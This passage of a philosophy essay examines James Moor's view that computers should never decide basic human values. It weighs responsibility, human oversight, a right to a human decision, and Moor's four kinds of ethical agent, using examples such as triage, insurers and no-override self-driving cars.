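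According to The Decision Lab's *Why Humans, Not Algorithms, Must Keep Authority Over Ethical Decisions*, an IBM training manual from the 1970s stated that nobody can hold a computer accountable and that it therefore "must never make a management decision". Moor agreed about accountability but rejected the conclusion. On his view, a manager may let a computer schedule deliveries if she has good evidence that it does this well, and she answers for the results. If she uses it without such evidence, she acts irresponsibly even if every truck arrives on time.

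He also thought that people could be irresponsible by insisting on making decisions they should leave to computers. He suggested that some of the most humane decisions may come from nonhuman decision makers.

Moor said little about which people are responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* takes four senses of "responsibility" from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, and they help with cases like that of the man whom identity software mistook for a fraudster. The software is responsible in the sense that it caused his loss. The bank's fraud team was responsible for checking the match as part of its role. The company that sold the software may be liable for damages. The fourth sense is the capacity to understand what a norm requires and to control one's conduct accordingly, which Moor's computers lack.

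Even so, the man may find nobody who will accept the blame. The encyclopedia describes several obstacles to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum identified. Many people work on a large program, so each can point to the others. Everyone expects bugs, so everyone excuses them. The programmer usually made the mistake, while the user's action did the harm. Owners profit from software without having to answer for it, and it is easy to blame the computer. Nissenbaum recommended strict liability for defective consumer software and for software that greatly affects people, which would make its makers pay for harm even if nobody could prove they were careless. Companies would then have a financial reason to ask Moor's questions, which he feared economic pressure would discourage them from asking.

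Some philosophers have argued that computers might be responsible for decisions. William Bechtel thought a computer could be responsible for its intentional decisions, although people would still be responsible for preparing it for that role. Moor set aside the question of whether a computer could be a person, but that question also matters for his ban. It seems reasonable to insist that a tool serve our ends, but not that a person do so. If some computers were persons, we could no longer assume that it would be a mistake to sacrifice some of our own welfare for theirs.

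### Oversight and practical judgment

Kuflik reserved more for people than Moor did, because he also wanted them to keep overseeing the computer. According to the encyclopedia, he distinguished between overriding a computer's individual decisions and reviewing its work periodically, guided by how people deal with experts. For example, a patient does not interfere during an operation, but she can choose a different surgeon next time.

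This is more convincing than a rule the encyclopedia attributes to the philosopher John Ladd, that people must always be able to take back control when a computer's error could be disastrous. In Moor's driving example, people cause more disasters by taking back control than they prevent, so Ladd's rule would increase the danger it is meant to reduce, whereas Kuflik would only require somebody to check how the cars are performing.

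Kuflik warned that people who rely too heavily on programs may lose touch with the human experience that went into them. If a hospital leaves triage to a computer for twenty years, the doctors who once chose between patients themselves will retire. Their replacements can read the program's weights but may not know whether those weights are sensible. Moor gave people a continuing duty to question computers, but he did not say how they would keep the knowledge this requires.

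Part of this knowledge is what Aristotle called *phronēsis*, or practical wisdom. Someone who has it can see what a particular situation requires, even if no rule covers it, and can learn from bad judgments. Suppose the man of 65 is the only person who can run the hospital's oxygen plant. A good doctor might realize that this matters, although the triage formula does not account for jobs. If computers cannot do the same, people cannot just choose the weights and leave the rest to the computers.

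This objection is about computers' competence, so it is not the reason for Moor's ban, and he would have treated it as an empirical question. A hospital could give doctors and a computer the same unusual cases and have experienced people compare the answers, as the MYCIN researchers did. But the judges would need practical wisdom themselves to recognize a good answer, so the test works only while some people can still decide well without the computer.

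### The argument from dignity

Kuflik thought it can also matter who brings about an outcome, and that we can use this to test any theory that judges lives only by results. Recent writers have developed this point into the claim that people are sometimes entitled to have another person decide about them.

The usual answer to claims of a right to a human decision closely resembles Moor's instrumental view. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls it the Better Decision Argument, which holds that the principles that seem to support such a right support only a right to a *better* decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

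Susienka argues that a better decision may not be enough. She is concerned with decisions people make because of their role, such as a judge's duty to a defendant or a doctor's to a patient. In her view, someone who receives a life sentence, or learns that an insurer will not pay for treatment that could save her, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what is at stake in her particular life. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight" and regards it as part of respecting someone as a human being. A computer does not bear that weight, even if experts agree that its decision is correct. She adds that people who hand over such decisions also degrade themselves, because they give up some of their capacity for judgment and responsibility.

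Suppose an insurer's human reviewers wrongly refuse a life-saving treatment to 6 patients in 1,000, while a program wrongly refuses it to 3. Moor could count respect as a benefit of human review, but he would surely have thought the lives of the 3 additional patients refused treatment matter more. Few patients would choose the human reviewers if they knew these figures. Susienka's case looks stronger where humans and programs make about the same number of mistakes, or where people disagree about what counts as a mistake, as they do in sentencing.

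Having a human make the decision also does not guarantee respect. An official who signs two hundred refusals in a morning bears little moral weight. To meet Susienka's standard, the insurer would have to give its reviewers enough time to think about each patient, which costs money that could pay for treatment.

Susienka gives reasons for caution about letting a program advise while a person decides. Professionals tend to follow a computer's recommendation even if they know its limitations. COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will commit another crime, was not meant to be used on its own, but she says that in practice it often has been. A judge who always accepts its score is leaving the decision to the program.

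Susienka argues for a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, and wants the public to debate which ones. Moor's ban supports her call for debate, because deciding how much accuracy to give up for the sake of respect means setting priorities among basic values. People should not leave that decision to a computer, or assume that the more accurate decision maker should always be chosen.

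### Machines that reason about ethics

Moor continued to consider whether computers could deal with moral questions in *Is Ethics Computable?* (1995) and *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006). In the 2006 article, he observed that people cannot say whether machine ethics exists until they agree on what counts as machine ethics. On one view it obviously exists, because humans are machines and humans have ethics.

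Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent:

- *Ethical-impact agents* have good or bad effects on people, whether or not anyone intended them.
- *Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations built into their design, such as an autopilot that engineers have made safe.
- *Explicit ethical agents* work out what to do by using ethical principles.
- *Full ethical agents* can make and defend moral judgments as an ordinary adult does.

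A machine needs very little to count as an ethical-impact agent. Moor's examples in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, published in Philosophy Now, include a digital watch that helps its owner keep appointments on time and the robots that ride racing camels in Qatar, which reduce the need to exploit children as jockeys. In *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield thinks it is a fairly small step from having an ethical impact to being an implicit ethical agent, and a much bigger one to being an explicit ethical agent. He sees a "huge gulf" between explicit ethical agents and full ethical agents, which would almost certainly need something close to human intelligence.

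In 2006 Moor regarded explicit ethical agents as the current challenge for researchers. He called the work important but thought it would be extremely difficult without a better understanding of ethics, machine learning and cognition. This fits the empirical position he took in 1979, when he would not say in advance what computers could learn to do.

Explicit ethical agents are less clearly consistent with his ban. If people choose the principles and the machine only applies them, the machine does not decide our basic values. But Moor mentioned that such agents might oversee the movements of emergency teams after a disaster. The machine might then have to choose whether to send the only team to one badly injured child nearby or to three adults farther away who may already be dead. If its principles conflict, it has to give one of them priority.

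Moor could say that people should settle such conflicts in advance, but after an earthquake the machine will face some that nobody foresaw, and it may have to act before it can consult anyone. He could instead allow it to set a provisional priority, which people would later review and could reverse. The review would protect their authority over future emergencies but would come too late for the child. Moor did not rule out a computer that only gives ethical advice, and such a computer fits the ban more easily when somebody has time to take its advice.

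### The no-override car under the 1999 screen

Moor never applied his 1999 theory to his 1979 examples. The case of the cars that passengers cannot override is a good one to try, because he defended it entirely by its results. Suppose that a country where 100 million people ride in computer-driven cars has three options, with these invented figures:

| Policy | Deaths a year | Deaths of people who could have saved themselves by taking over |
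|---|---|---|
| Passengers can take the wheel | 1,000 | 0 |
| Passengers can only make the car pull over | 420 | 10 |
| Passengers cannot intervene | 400 | 20 |

If the country wants only to prevent deaths, it should not let passengers intervene. On Moor's 1979 view, this argument is persuasive, although he also let people consider other values.

In 1999 Moor would have started by asking what kind of policy a company follows when it removes the controls because it believes its cars drive better than people. That company has to accept that every company with the same belief may do so. Some companies will be wrong about their cars, and their passengers will have no way to save themselves. An impartial person would therefore want more than the company's opinion, and could reasonably insist that an outside body check the crash records, that regulators be able to take the cars off the road, and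 that passengers know before they get in that they cannot take over.

Given these conditions, someone under the blindfold has a strong reason to accept the policy. She does not know whether she will be one of the 20 people who could have saved themselves or one of the hundreds who would have died because somebody grabbed the wheel. Many of those hundreds may be pedestrians, who never chose the risk.

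She may still object that a button to make the car pull over would be better. With the button, 20 more people would die each year, an added risk of one in five million for each rider. She might gladly accept that risk to avoid being locked in a moving car she cannot stop. Another impartial judge might think that nobody should die for the sake of a button. If the objector considers the policy without a button unjust, the strict screen removes that policy and the lenient screen keeps it. The policy with a button probably passes both screens, and Moor let people choose it if it is good enough, even though it does not save the most lives.

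For the cars, the screen mostly adds conditions to Moor's 1979 answer, but in other cases it can reverse that answer. A government agency, for example, might have a program that decides disability claims more accurately than its staff. Claimants distrust the program and file pointless appeals when they know about it, so the agency keeps it secret and has clerks sign the letters. If secrecy leads to more correct decisions and faster payments, it seems justified on the instrumental view. Under the screen, however, the agency could keep its program secret only if every agency were allowed to conceal who or what makes its decisions. An impartial person has good reason to refuse that permission, because some of the programs would be bad and the people they harmed would not know what to challenge.

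The two theories can be partly reconciled. Moor ended his 1979 list of basic goals with "etc.", so justice could be one of them, and he left it to people to set the priorities. If they put justice first, then under the instrumental view they should also reject the secret program. In that sense, the 1999 theory sets a priority that the earlier article left open. But someone who followed only the earlier article could give justice a low priority without contradicting it, and Moor no longer allowed that in 1999.

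The screen also provides a better argument for the ban than Moor gave in 1979. A blindfolded judge should reject a policy that lets people give a computer the power to choose the basic goals for everyone it affects, because she does not know whose values the computer will discard. The people who trust it may also be mistaken, and they may be unable to correct their mistake afterward, because they will judge the change by the goals the computer gave them. She should also refuse to let slaveholders choose everyone's goals, so this argument does not depend on assuming that "our ends" include hers.

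However, it does not support a ban as broad as Moor's. Suppose a lonely man asks a computer what he should live for and decides to do whatever it answers, as long as this harms nobody else. An impartial person could let everyone do the same, much as she lets people join monasteries. Moor said that computers should *never* decide our basic goals, but to justify stopping this man he would need a reason more like Kuflik's, that nobody and nothing else can appropriately live some parts of the man's life for him.
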